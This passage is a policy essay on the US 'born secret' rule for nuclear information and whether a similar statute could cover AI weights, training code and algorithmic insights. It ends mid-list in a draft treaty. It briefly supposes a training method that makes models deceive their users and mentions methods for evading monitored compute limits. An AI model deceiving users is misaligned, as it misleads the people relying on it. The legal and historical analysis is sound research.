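# Treating an emerging technology as classified from the start: the nuclear precedent and its application to AI

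## What it means for information to be classified from the start

In United States law, information is *born classified*, or *born secret*, if its subject makes it secret from the moment it is created, no matter who creates it. Other government information becomes secret only when someone decides that it should be. The born-classified rule covers only nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. It comes from the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and replaced in 1954 with a revised Act of the same name. The Act calls this information Restricted Data, and the classification specialist Arvin Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, describes the born-classified concept as unique to it.

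### Secrecy by decision and secrecy by subject

The ordinary classification system rests on Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009. Its text, the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), lists four conditions that must all hold before information can be classified. An official with authority to classify must make the decision. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The information must belong to one of eight listed subjects, which range from military plans to the development of weapons of mass destruction. And the official must reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage.

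Some smaller provisions also limit classification. An official who has significant doubt about whether information needs to be classified must leave it unclassified. Officials may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security, or classify anything to conceal a violation of law or spare an agency embarrassment. The order does have a procedure that looks a little like born secrecy. If a government employee, contractor or grantee who has no authority to classify produces something that seems to need protection, that person must guard it and send it to the competent agency, which has 30 days to decide. But this provisional secrecy binds only people who already have ties to the government, and the information stays secret only if an official classifies it.

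These rules still apply, and the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, from August 2026, names the 2009 order as their source. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* cites an Air Force notice from the same month, according to which hundreds of officials have the authority to classify, and their outdated tools contribute to high error rates and frequent overclassification. Requiring an official to decide whether information should be classified therefore does not guarantee that officials will classify sparingly.

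Under the Atomic Energy Act, data on a listed subject are classified from the start because of their subject. Officials consider potential harm only when deciding whether to declassify them. Quist notes that ordinary classification requires judgment both to classify information and to declassify it, while these data, known as Restricted Data, at least in theory require it only for declassification. Where the two systems overlap, the Act prevails, because the executive order governing ordinary classification leaves Restricted Data to the Act.

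| | Ordinary classification (Executive Order 13526) | Restricted Data (Atomic Energy Act) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers secrecy | An authorised official's decision about information that the government owns, produces or controls | The subject of the data, from the moment of creation |
| Who is bound | Government employees, contractors, licensees and grantees, on pain of administrative sanctions | Everyone, including private people who never had access to a government secret |
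| Must anyone show harm? | Yes. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage | No. Risk matters only for release |
| How long secrecy lasts | Usually up to 10 years, or 25 if the official so decides; historically valuable records come out automatically after 25 years unless an exemption applies | No fixed term. It lasts until officials declassify the data |
| Who can end it | The official who classified the information, a successor or supervisor, or another official with delegated authority; an appeals panel and the President stand above them | The Department of Energy, or Energy and Defense jointly for data on military use, with the President settling disagreements between them |

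The Office of Nuclear and National Security Information's *History of Classification and Declassification* (1996), an Energy Department account, notes that Congress and the President chose to control nuclear information by statute, which applies to all citizens, because they wanted stricter regulation and enforcement than an executive order allows. The Espionage Act separately punishes unauthorised retention of "national defense information", even by people outside the ordinary classification system, but it does not make a private person's new idea classified.

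The issue in the last row of the table became a public dispute when Donald Trump claimed to have declassified documents he took from the White House after his first term. The Inquirer's *Trump lacked power to declassify secret nuclear arms document, experts say* quotes Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, who said the claim was irrelevant to nuclear weapons information because it was secret "by law" and not by executive order. In *Can Trump Just Declare Nuclear Secrets Unclassified?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2022) also thought it unlikely that an appeal to presidential authority would work for Restricted Data. Under a similar statute, a President who came to regret the secrecy might be unable to lift it alone.

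### How nuclear information got its own law

Physicists who feared a German bomb were holding back papers on nuclear fission before the government asked them to. But the secrecy system that Congress inherited in 1945 was the Army's, developed within the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. Quist records two of its rules. People had to need information to do their jobs, and they could have only as much as their jobs required. Legally, the project's secrets were ordinary ones, which officials classified under an executive order of 1940.

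Congress then spent almost a year deciding what should follow. The May–Johnson bill of October 1945 would have kept the whole field under military control, with severe penalties for disclosure, and atomic scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge led the opposition that defeated it. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that December. His first draft provided for civilian control and tried to separate "basic scientific information", which would be free, from "related technical information", which would be restricted. The distinction proved unworkable, and one witness told the Senate committee that basic knowledge and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion".

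In December 1945, the physicist Leo Szilard also told the senators that the wartime secrecy rules had delayed the bomb project by keeping scientists in separate compartments. Without the rules, he said, the United States would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. This was one participant's judgment of what would have happened, and he disliked the rules. Then, early in 1946, news broke of Soviet atomic espionage in the United States and Canada. Congress dropped the distinction between science and technique and put nearly everything under control. According to the Office of Nuclear and National Security Information, the title of the section on information changed from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information", a small sign of the new mood.

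The Act became law on August 1, 1946. It gave a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission a monopoly over the field. The government controlled the work from uranium mining to the finished weapon, and owned essentially all the country's fissionable material. Secrecy and the monopoly reinforced each other. Rindzevičiūtė (2023), in *RJISSF Roundtable 15-11*, a scholarly discussion of Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy, describes the aim of the secrecy as securing government ownership of the arsenal. The secrecy soon caused problems for the government itself. Only people whom the Commission had cleared could see Restricted Data, and clearance took so long that some soldiers finished their enlistments before receiving it. The limits on sharing information with other countries also made it hard to train with the British and French.

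By the early 1950s American companies wanted to build power reactors, and President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to offer nuclear technology to friendly countries under Atoms for Peace, the programme he announced in December 1953. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed both. It relaxed the test for releasing information, permitted more sharing abroad, and created what became Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. This information mostly concerns the military use of weapons, and the armed forces can handle it under their own clearances. In 1955 the Commission began issuing permits that let businesses see Restricted Data useful for civilian work. The Act lists both the control of Restricted Data and "widespread participation" in the peaceful uses of atomic energy among its purposes (GovInfo, 2023).

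The definition of Restricted Data hardly changed, so after 1954 private companies were doing research in a field where anything they discovered might immediately be secret by law.

### The definition, term by term

The definition in the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982) begins with "all data concerning" and then lists three subjects.

- "Design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons". Utilization is simply use, and much of what is known about military use can move to Formerly Restricted Data. Congress added "design" in 1954; the 1946 text had only manufacture and utilization. A neighbouring statute, OpenJurist's *50 USC 47f*, has a definition of "atomic weapon": a device using atomic energy whose principal purpose is to serve as a weapon, a prototype or a test device, or to help develop one. A missile that carries the device and can be separated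 from it is not part of the weapon.
- "The production of special nuclear material". This means plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235, and any other material that the Commission adds to the list. The 1946 phrase was "fissionable material". Quist traces the change to research on nuclear fusion, which uses fuels such as tritium that the older phrase did not obviously cover.
- "The use of special nuclear material in the production of energy". This takes in reactors, including civilian ones. In 1946 the last word was "power".

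The definition excludes data that officials have declassified or removed from the Restricted Data category, and data can leave the category in no other way. The definition has no harm test or expiry date, and it applies regardless of who produced the data or in what country. It also does not call the data "classified". Lawyers infer that status because the Act provides for declassifying the data.

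The 1954 changes hold a lesson for anyone drafting a new law. Congress had to revise the list of subjects within eight years because the technology had changed, even though the government then owned almost all of it and knew better than anyone how it was likely to develop.

### How "all data" came to mean all data

In his book *Restricted Data*, Wellerstein wrote that the 1946 statute "was open to the interpretation" that nuclear weapons information is born secret wherever it comes from (quoted in Harris (2021), *How nuclear information has been hidden*). This is a more cautious claim than saying that Congress intended that result. In his 2022 article, Wellerstein dates the very literal reading of the statute's phrase "all data" to later practice, as officials came over the years to apply it to a discovery by anyone, whether or not that person worked for the government.

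On that account, the drafters may well not have foreseen the born-secret reading. This is easy to believe because in 1946 essentially all American nuclear information had originated inside one secret project, which a government monopoly was about to take over, and a private discovery would have seemed a remote possibility. Quist gives some evidence on the other side. He finds in the legislative history that Congress was much more interested in tight control than in dissemination, and he explains the concept by the fear that a new discovery might matter so much to national security that it needed control immediately. Still, Congress could have wanted strict control without having thought about amateurs working from public sources. It seems safest to say that the statute's wording allowed the born-secret reading and that officials later adopted it.

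Officials applied the Atomic Energy Act case by case. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut part of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the mid-to-late 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop private research on enriching uranium in gas centrifuges, and they stopped. A Commission guidebook of about 1973 went further and treated information about foreign nuclear programmes as Restricted Data unless the Commission had specifically removed it. Most of these episodes rested on requests that people obeyed, so they are evidence of how officials read the statute but little evidence of whether a court would have agreed. The government sued only one publisher for refusing, in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), and it dropped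 the case before any final ruling.

The Act forbids passing Restricted Data to people without authorisation, but it does not forbid working it out. Taken literally, the rule could therefore leave someone without a security clearance with no right to possess Restricted Data they had created, as Quist points out.

A broad category is also easier to misuse. Drawing on Wellerstein, Harris recounts how the Commission covertly extended the category to information that might hurt its own position, including experiments in the late 1940s in which American scientists injected terminally ill patients with plutonium without their knowledge. Ordinary classification could also have hidden these experiments, since they were government secrets, but officials have less to explain when a category covers a broad subject and has no harm test.

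In practice the government has relaxed the rule. Research on most new methods of separating isotopes, the step that turns natural uranium into weapons material, could proceed openly until it showed a reasonable potential for producing practical quantities. Since 1998 an Energy Department regulation has required the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to decide personally, and in writing, before the department treats privately generated information as Restricted Data. The Secretary first did so in June 2001, for information about a laser method of separating isotopes. In legal theory no official has to decide that information is classified, but for private work an official now does, though the decision is supposed to recognise that the information was already secret.

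### Nuclear secrets, government secrets and AI knowledge

People who discuss secrecy and artificial intelligence can easily mean different things, and different law applies to each.

An AI model is one more place from which nuclear secrets might leak. The relevant law is the existing Atomic Energy Act, and the question is whether machine-generated text can count as Restricted Data.

The government also has secrets about AI, such as the results of its own tests or the uses that intelligence agencies make of a model. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order provides for classified benchmarking of AI models, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), a machine-generated summary that no editor has yet reviewed. The government needs no new statute to protect secrets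 of this kind. If it produces or controls the test results, an authorised official can classify them under the 2009 order.

Congress could write a rule that made AI knowledge itself secret by applying the words "all data concerning" to, for example, the training of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Depending on the wording, the rule might cover model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a working model together with the code to run them. It might also cover algorithmic insights, meaning ideas for building or training models better, some of which fit in a few lines of code. If it did, such an idea would be classified as soon as a company engineer or a graduate student had it, before anyone in government had heard of it.

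No rule of this kind is known to be in force for AI, and there is little precedent for extending the nuclear one. Quist cites the philosopher Sissela Bok, who wrote in 1982 that the National Security Agency had tried to extend the born-secret idea to cryptography by voluntary agreement, without legislation. When Congress set the nuclear rules in 1946, the government already owned the field, and private researchers entered later, under rules already in place. An AI rule would instead apply to a field in which private companies build most frontier models and much of the underlying science is already published.

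## Estimating how much delay secrecy would buy

Secrecy slows a rival only if the rival would otherwise have learned the information sooner. Companies and scientists already keep some of their work secret, so a born-classified law usually adds less delay than the total time the information stays secret. The law also slows people at home who would have built on that work. Anyone proposing such a law for AI should therefore estimate, at least roughly, how much it would delay rivals and how much it would delay people at home.

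### The graphite paper and the German reactor

The best nuclear evidence for secrecy comes from a measurement that American physicists kept out of the journals in 1940. It indicated that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor to sustain the chain reaction. Quist thinks the paper reporting it was probably the most important that scientists withheld voluntarily. The American reactor programme went on to use graphite. German scientists got similar measurements wrong and turned to heavy water, a scarce alternative. They never had enough of it for their key experiments.

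*Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor work in several countries, dates the German mistake to January 1941. Walter Bothe, at Heidelberg, measured the diffusion length of neutrons in graphite, which is roughly how far they spread before the graphite absorbs them. He got about 35 centimetres instead of the correct figure of about 50, and concluded that graphite would not work. Germany then depended on heavy water from Norway, and Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly disrupted the supply. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

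That is plausible, but historians disagree about what Bothe got wrong. The physicist Werner Heisenberg, a leading figure in the German programme, said in 1967 that air between the graphite pieces had spoiled the experiment. Others suspect impurities such as boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) finds that both Bothe and Enrico Fermi, who worked on the American side, used an incorrect value for how carbon scatters neutrons. It also concludes that Bothe was right about the graphite Germany had, which was impractical for a reactor. If so, the American paper would not have given the Germans better graphite, though they might have learned from it that better graphite was worth making. Withholding the paper may well have delayed Germany, but nobody can say by how many months, and the raids on the heavy water supply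 contributed to the same delay.

The physicists also did all this without a law. When they raised the subject with the government's uranium committee in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer told them to impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, because the government would do nothing. Their system didn't catch everything. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper on making the element now called plutonium, but soon afterwards the *Physical Review* printed a Berkeley report that contained a clue to the same idea, and British scientists were irritated enough to have their embassy protest. The silence itself also alerted a Soviet specialist, who noticed how few articles on the atomic nucleus American journals were printing and concluded that the United States had classified the subject.

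Secrecy also slowed the Americans. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the uranium committee, failed to circulate a British report on the feasibility of a bomb, and his colleague Gregory Breit was secretive about a line of neutron research. Quist judges that together they probably delayed the American bomb "for a significant time".

### Material and plant

Even a government that knew everything about nuclear weapons would still have had to make the fuel. In his study of the atomic bomb's development, Ord (2022) lists "technique" and "work" as separate requirements for each method of separating uranium isotopes, and lists both understanding graphite and acquiring it for a graphite reactor. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal obstacles to restricting dangerous AI in the United States, likewise note that scientists had freely published the basic science of fission over the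 preceding decades, and that weapons required infrastructure as well as discovery.

Scarce material can make a secret more valuable. If each attempt needs an expensive plant, a rival who does not know which method works may spend years on the wrong one. But scarcity also makes it hard to tell what secrecy achieved. Mark and Scher count nine states with nuclear weapons and no widely publicised case of a non-state group that has one, and they suggest that the nuclear secrecy rules may have helped indirectly. They may have, but the record would look much the same if nuclear weapons had stayed rare almost entirely because plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to get.

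### Espionage and the Nth Country Experiment

The Manhattan Project had strict compartments, vetted staff and a wartime public that asked few questions. Soviet agents infiltrated it anyway, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against a race to build superhuman AI, cites this breach as evidence that perfect security is impossible. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how researchers use the comparison, Ord expects that key AI ideas would leak about as fast as nuclear secrets did during the war, even with security like that of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. He expects rival teams would therefore stay close behind.

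Espionage is especially weak evidence for a born-classified rule, because the people who passed on the Manhattan Project's secrets were insiders who already had a duty to keep them. Such a rule mainly adds a duty for outsiders, who had no access to the secrets, so it would have done little to prevent this leak. It is less certain how much time the spying saved the Soviet Union, which still had to obtain uranium and build reactors.

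The Nth Country Experiment tested what outsiders could do without leaked information. Its name refers to a worry in the early 1960s that another, unknown country would be the next to get the bomb. In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon using only public sources. A third, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes declassified records, describes how the experiment worked.

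The participants could use unclassified computing and technical help but had to avoid classified information. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because the managers worried that the participants might learn from a raised eyebrow that they were on the right track. They also received clearances, since any weapon design they produced would be born classified.

The laboratory had planned for one year, but the designers didn't finish their draft report until December 1966 and held a "hypothetical test" the following April, about three years after they started. According to a State Department notice, they worked part-time, and their total effort was recorded as "three man years". James Frank, a Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, later told them that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. They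 could have finished sooner, but they chose the harder of two approaches, partly because it interested them more. Reviewers pointed out that a real government might prefer quick results.

This is strong evidence that by the mid-1960s secrecy could not keep a basic design from a few capable people for long, but weaker evidence about secrecy in 1945. The designers knew that a bomb could be built, which the Los Alamos scientists had not known, and they had twenty years of published work on explosives and nuclear physics. All three were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs, and Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. They also did not have to produce any plutonium. A Livermore estimate made for the experiment put a typical production facility at $60 million, with several hundred staff and running costs of about $10 million a year. The designers saw no way to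 design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing, so secrecy may have remained more useful for the more advanced weapon.

Frank also made a point that supports the case for secrecy. He thought stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but understanding was much harder to transfer. Many people after the war believed instead that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few pieces of paper. Sociologists call what the blueprints leave out tacit knowledge, the skill people pick up by doing the work with others who already know how.

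### Chips, weights and ideas

Mark and Scher compare AI chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science. The comparison is useful as long as one remembers that a frontier AI model also has weights, which have no close counterpart in the nuclear case.

Chips are the closest match to plutonium. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes them as expensive and specialised, with a concentrated supply chain, and says that frontier development needs thousands of them. It puts the price of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips at roughly $500,000 in 2025 prices. A government can count chips and restrict their sale without making any idea secret. If a lack of chips is the main thing holding a rival back, secrecy would add little delay.

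However, better algorithms let a developer train a model of a given capability with fewer chips, as Scher and colleagues point out. No idea let a nuclear program turn a kilogram of natural uranium into a kilogram of plutonium, but ideas about training can partly make up for missing hardware. So a rival that is short of chips has the most to gain from learning a leader's methods, and the strongest reason to look for methods of its own.

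A thief who copies the file containing a model's weights has a working model if he also has the code and enough chips to run it, and he needs very little of the tacit knowledge that Frank had in mind. *The Manhattan Trap* warns that rivals could close a gap quickly and cheaply in this way. But weights stay secret until someone steals or releases them, because a rival can't work them out by reasoning and would get different numbers by training a comparable model. A company that sells access to its model already wants to prevent theft. It may lack good enough security, but declaring the weights born classified would not provide it.

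*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats both weights and research ideas as core information to protect, but calls security that could withstand a superpower implausible. It aims instead for security against terrorist groups and against insiders who would release a model out of conviction. One reason it gives is that restricting core research to people with security clearances would take some of the leader's best people off the work. A double-digit percentage of researchers at AI companies are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a clearance.

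A born-classified law would make the most difference for algorithmic insights, which are also the hardest secrets to keep. An engineer who changes jobs still knows them, and another team can discover them independently. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, says that commercial interests increasingly keep such insights unpublished, and that securing them is probably more neglected than securing model weights. A law would gain less because companies already hide some of what it would cover. Weak security leaves more room for improvement, but the law would gain from this only if it led companies to protect their insights better.

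How far rival AI models trail the leaders is a different quantity from how long an AI secret would last, and even a perfect estimate of the first would not establish the second. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States stopped AI development on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. These are rough judgments, now about a year old, and anyone drafting a law would need newer ones that treat open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) separately from closed foreign ones.

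A capability lag reflects differences in chips, money, data and staff as well as ideas, so it is a poor measure of how long ideas stay secret. A Chinese laboratory could learn an American training method the day after its invention and still need a year to buy the chips to use it. It could also match the American model by a method of its own without ever learning the original one, in which case the lag would be short even though the secret was kept. Release dates make the lag harder to measure, because a company may hold a finished model back for months. Finding out how long ideas stay secret would require following particular ideas from the day someone had them to the day a rival used them.

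### A worked illustration

The arithmetic of a secret is simple enough to do by hand. **The numbers here are invented for illustration, and are not estimates for AI.**

Suppose that rivals rediscover an idea at a constant rate of 1/8 a month, which would take eight months on average, and that leaks occur at a constant rate of 1/12 a month, which would take twelve. Suppose also that neither event affects the chance of the other. Whichever comes first ends the secret, so the rates add up to 1/8 + 1/12 = 5/24 a month. The secret therefore lasts 24/5 = 4.8 months on average.

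The delay would vary widely around the average. The chance that the idea is still secret after *t* months is e^(−5*t*/24), which gives 29% at six months and 8% at a year. Half of such secrets would be known within about 3.3 months. Rediscovery would end 60% of them and leaks the other 40%.

| Case | Rediscovery rate per month | Leak rate per month | Average life of the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1/8 | 1/12 | 4.8 months |
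| Half as many leaks | 1/8 | 1/24 | 6.0 months |
| No leaks at all | 1/8 | 0 | 8.0 months |
| Twice as many leaks | 1/8 | 1/6 | 3.4 months |
| Rediscovery half as fast | 1/16 | 1/12 | 6.9 months |
| Rediscovery twice as fast | 1/4 | 1/12 | 3.0 months |

Perfect security would extend the secret to only eight months, because rivals could still work out the idea on their own. Security spending therefore adds less delay when many teams are close to the same idea, and an American statute would not stop a laboratory in another country from discovering it independently.

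The benefit of a secrecy law also depends on what would have happened without it. If the inventor would have published at once, the law adds the full 4.8 months of delay. If the company would have kept the idea as a trade secret, with twice the leaks, the idea would have stayed secret for 3.4 months anyway, so the law adds only about 1.4. The law may also slow the company's own uncleared engineers, who might, for example, lose three months waiting for permission to use the idea. If a month matters equally to both sides, that wait would leave the country about 1.6 months worse off against its rival in the trade-secret case, but 1.8 months better off if the inventor would have published.

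A rival may need several secret ideas before any of them is useful, which would lengthen the delay. If it needs three, each independent and with the starting rates, it waits 8.8 months on average for the last one. Other complications would shorten the delay. Rediscovery probably speeds up once a company releases a product that proves the thing can be done, much as knowing that the bomb worked helped the Livermore physicists. And a rival who notices that a subject has gone quiet, as the Soviet specialist did, may start to look there. I would trust the formula much more to compare two versions of a rule than to predict how many months of delay either would produce.

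### What secrecy would hide from the public

Secrecy can do harm besides causing delay. Aryeh Neier, a former head of the American Civil Liberties Union, warned in the magazine *Index on Censorship* in February 1980 that the government could use the born-secret doctrine to suppress reporting on nuclear accidents and contamination. He gave three examples of events he believed the public had not heard enough about, which support his warning to different degrees.

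His best example is Rocky Flats, a nuclear weapons plant near Denver that began operating in 1952 and released plutonium and uranium into the air several times. According to *Public Awareness and Resistance to Rocky Flats (1970-1989)*, a history by Rocky Flats Nuclear Guardianship, a campaign group critical of the plant, most people in the area knew nothing of the danger until two scientists, Edward Martell and Stuart Poet, found plutonium outside the plant after a fire in May 1969. Whatever one thinks of the group's politics, it matters that outsiders discovered the contamination by measuring it themselves.

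Neier's second example was the crash of an American B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs at Palomares, Spain, in January 1966. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium over about two square kilometres, and the Americans needed 80 days to find the bomb that had fallen into the sea. Officials could withhold details, but they could hardly hide a search of that size, so Palomares is weak evidence that secrecy can conceal an accident.

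In the third case, a B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961. People nearby could know about the crash, but not how close one of the bombs had come to exploding. According to a declassified account that appeared in the press in 2013, a single safety switch prevented the explosion. How a weapon's safety devices behave is information about its design, so the born-secret rule covered the fact that the public most needed. Still, ordinary military secrecy could have hidden much of the same information, and none of the three cases proves that the nuclear statute made the difference.

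Secrecy can also damage the agency that relies on it. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a study written mainly with the Energy Department in mind, says that needless secrecy about fallout from weapons tests probably contributed significantly to the public's loss of trust in the Atomic Energy Commission. The study also describes how the British navy chose an inferior system for aiming its guns in 1912 and 1913, largely because secrecy surrounded the choice, and suffered for it at the Battle of Jutland.

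An AI statute worded as broadly as the nuclear one could apply to a university researcher who discovered that a common training method makes models deceive their users. She could tell the government but not the people using the models, and she could tell the companies using the method only if their staff had clearances. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) draws a parallel with computer security, where industry long argued that openness would harm innovation. Openness grew anyway and does not appear to have crippled the industry. The parallel is imperfect, because a company can often fix a software flaw with an update, but nobody can take back a training method once a hostile government has it.

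Supporters of secrecy can reasonably reply that reviewers with clearances could do the work. They could see far more than outsiders do now, including weights and training records that companies do not publish. The nuclear system had such people, and engineers inside it understood the Goldsboro bomb's weakness long before the public did. A drafter could also give cleared reviewers a right of access, a budget that the developer does not control, and a duty to report failures to Congress.

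I think this answers part of the objection. Cleared reviewers can find a fault, but the agency that clears them can also choose them, and if it ignores their report, they cannot take the evidence to the press. Other scientists cannot repeat their tests. The people who discovered the plutonium outside Rocky Flats had not been appointed as reviewers. A statute could let researchers publish failures and keep only the methods secret, but an outsider who wants to prove why a model failed will often have to describe how the developer trained it.

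## Deciding what information the law would cover

Under ordinary classification, a vague list of subjects does limited harm because an official still has to decide whether to classify each piece of information. A born-classified law removes that step, so Congress would have to settle in advance, in a few lines of text, questions that officials otherwise answer one at a time. For AI, Congress would have to do this even though the same training method can serve a drug company and an army equally well.

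The drafters of the nuclear law at least had physical objects to work from, since they could ask whether a fact helped someone make plutonium, enriched uranium or the weapon itself. Even so, the line between restricted and free information was hard to draw, and it later moved. Quist records that Senator McMahon's abandoned 1945 draft left "all results capable of accomplishment" free and restricted the techniques for accomplishing them. But a scientific paper normally reports both, since other scientists cannot check a result without knowing the method.

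Between 1955 and 1978, officials declassified a great deal of nuclear information, largely to help a civilian industry. Some of it helped other countries towards weapons more than anyone had expected, and India's 1974 nuclear test increased concern about this. In 1981 Congress let the Energy Department restrict certain information that it had already declassified. The Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group's *Report of the Nuclear Materials Production Working Group* (1997), part of a review of the department's secrecy rules, also cites Iraq, which tried to enrich uranium by a method that the United States had declassified many years before.

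### Classification at "adolescence"

The most useful nuclear precedent for someone drafting an AI law may be an exception to born secrecy for research on isotope separation. Researchers could work openly on a separation method until it showed a "reasonable potential for the separation of practical quantities of special nuclear material". Quist, who cites official notices of 1967 and 1972 for this rule, says that the information becomes classified only when it reaches "adolescence". The exception did not cover two methods of enriching uranium, gaseous diffusion and the gas centrifuge, and the Atomic Energy Commission had private companies stop their centrifuge research.

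By 1997, a method counted as "practical" if it could produce at least one critical mass, the smallest amount of material that sustains a chain reaction, in about a year. A method's concept and small-scale experiments stayed unclassified until enough evidence suggested that it could do so. Officials then protected what the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group calls core technologies, the features of design, manufacture and operation that make a process practical or efficient. The underlying theory remained public.

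The group recommended keeping this "excellent, long-standing policy". Laboratory research on separating isotopes has scientific value well beyond weapons, and officials save effort by ignoring schemes that will never work. Classifying a proposal suggests that the government takes it seriously, so waiting also keeps the department from giving an inventor unwarranted credibility. The group found that the government had rarely needed to classify private research in this area.

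SILEX, the laser process behind the first formal decision to classify private work, shows how long the open period can last. According to the Department of Energy (2001), an Australian company had been developing the process since 1992, and an American company bought the right to develop it further in 1996. The Secretary of Energy classified "certain elements" of it in June 2001, when the Australian company had been working on it for nine years. The notice does not mention the reasonable-potential test, so it does not show whether the process had only just passed it.

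The adolescence rule suits uranium because turning an idea for separating isotopes into a working plant takes much more work. The theory of many methods was in open journals by the 1990s, but each country that succeeded still had to rediscover and master many of the details. Officials could therefore leave the idea unclassified and still protect the engineering.

With AI, the published idea may be most of what a rival needs. If someone tests a training method on a small model and publishes the result, any large laboratory with enough chips might try it within weeks. An adolescence rule, which waits for proof that information is valuable, would take effect too late if the method then proved valuable at full scale. The rule would work better for information that exists only at full scale, such as the weights of a very large model or the settings that kept its training stable.

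### Five kinds of AI information

A statute could cover weights, training code, algorithmic insights, the results of capability tests, and the designs of chips and data centres. These categories differ a good deal in how much of the information is still secret.

Model weights are the easiest information to define because they are files. Secrecy would keep the finished model from anyone who lacked the money or skill to train one. The developer holds the files, and sometimes a cloud company that runs the model does too. But many weights are already public. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained above a fairly high level of computation by mid-2025, and thought it infeasible to stop people using the many whose weights would be openly available. A clause on weights would also have to deal with altered copies, because an engineer can change a stolen model's weights with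 a little more training and keep most of its value.

**Training code** divides the work among thousands of chips, feeds in the data and recovers when hardware fails. Secrecy would keep others from copying a leader's engineering work. But much of this software is open source, and companies build private additions on top of it, so a single program may contain both public and secret code. Many people also write it. Scher and colleagues note that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 lists 470 contributors and Google's report on Gemini 1.5 lists 1,135, though not all of them would have seen the code.

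The wording matters most for **algorithmic insights**. The same researchers' draft agreement usefully lists the methods behind frontier models. The list includes a model's architecture, the procedures for adjusting its weights, and the selection and generation of training data, but excludes prompting, which doesn't change the weights. The researchers cite research estimating that such ideas cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017 and which is the architecture behind most current language models, cut it by a factor of about 7.2 by itself.

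The number of people who hold such insights depends on what counts as one. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. A clause that covered only the best unpublished methods might affect the technical staff at the top companies, while one that covered general ideas about training could put anyone who takes an online course in AI under suspicion.

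A report on a model's capability tests might include a score, the questions behind it, and the method testers used to get the model to do something dangerous. Keeping the questions secret prevents developers from training a model to pass, and keeping the method secret prevents criminals from using it. The score mainly shows the public and rival companies how capable the model is. Developers already publish many scores, while government testers and outside evaluators hold others. Treating the whole report as one item would mean either hiding the score or releasing the method.

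**Chip and data-centre designs** most resemble the industrial knowledge that the nuclear law protects. Chip companies keep their designs secret, but buyers can examine the finished chips. Much of the knowledge is also held by foreign companies, such as the chip manufacturer TSMC in Taiwan and the equipment maker ASML in the Netherlands. An American secrecy law would be hard to enforce against most of their staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that the most relevant hardware companies employ around a million people, although the crucial researchers may number only a few thousand. Intelligence agencies probably already know where the large data centres are, so secrecy would mainly protect the centres' internal layout and security.

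A law need not treat all five alike. Mark and Scher discuss classification for research findings and a separate licensing system that would require developers to show a model was safe before releasing it. Weights would then fall under the licence, and the secrecy law could concentrate on ideas. Their version of classification would give chosen agencies the authority to classify different forms of research, so nothing would have to be classified from the start.

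### How a draft agreement defines restricted research

The most detailed attempt at a definition is in a treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The nonprofit wants governments to halt work towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The United States and China would lead the agreement. No government has adopted it, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

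The draft would stop research rather than merely keep it secret, which makes it harsher than a born-classified law. But both need to say which research they mean. Article VIII restricts work that "would materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or would make the agreement harder to verify. It names four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation needed
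- methods for spreading training across many sites, if they would allow development outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the limits on computation
- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
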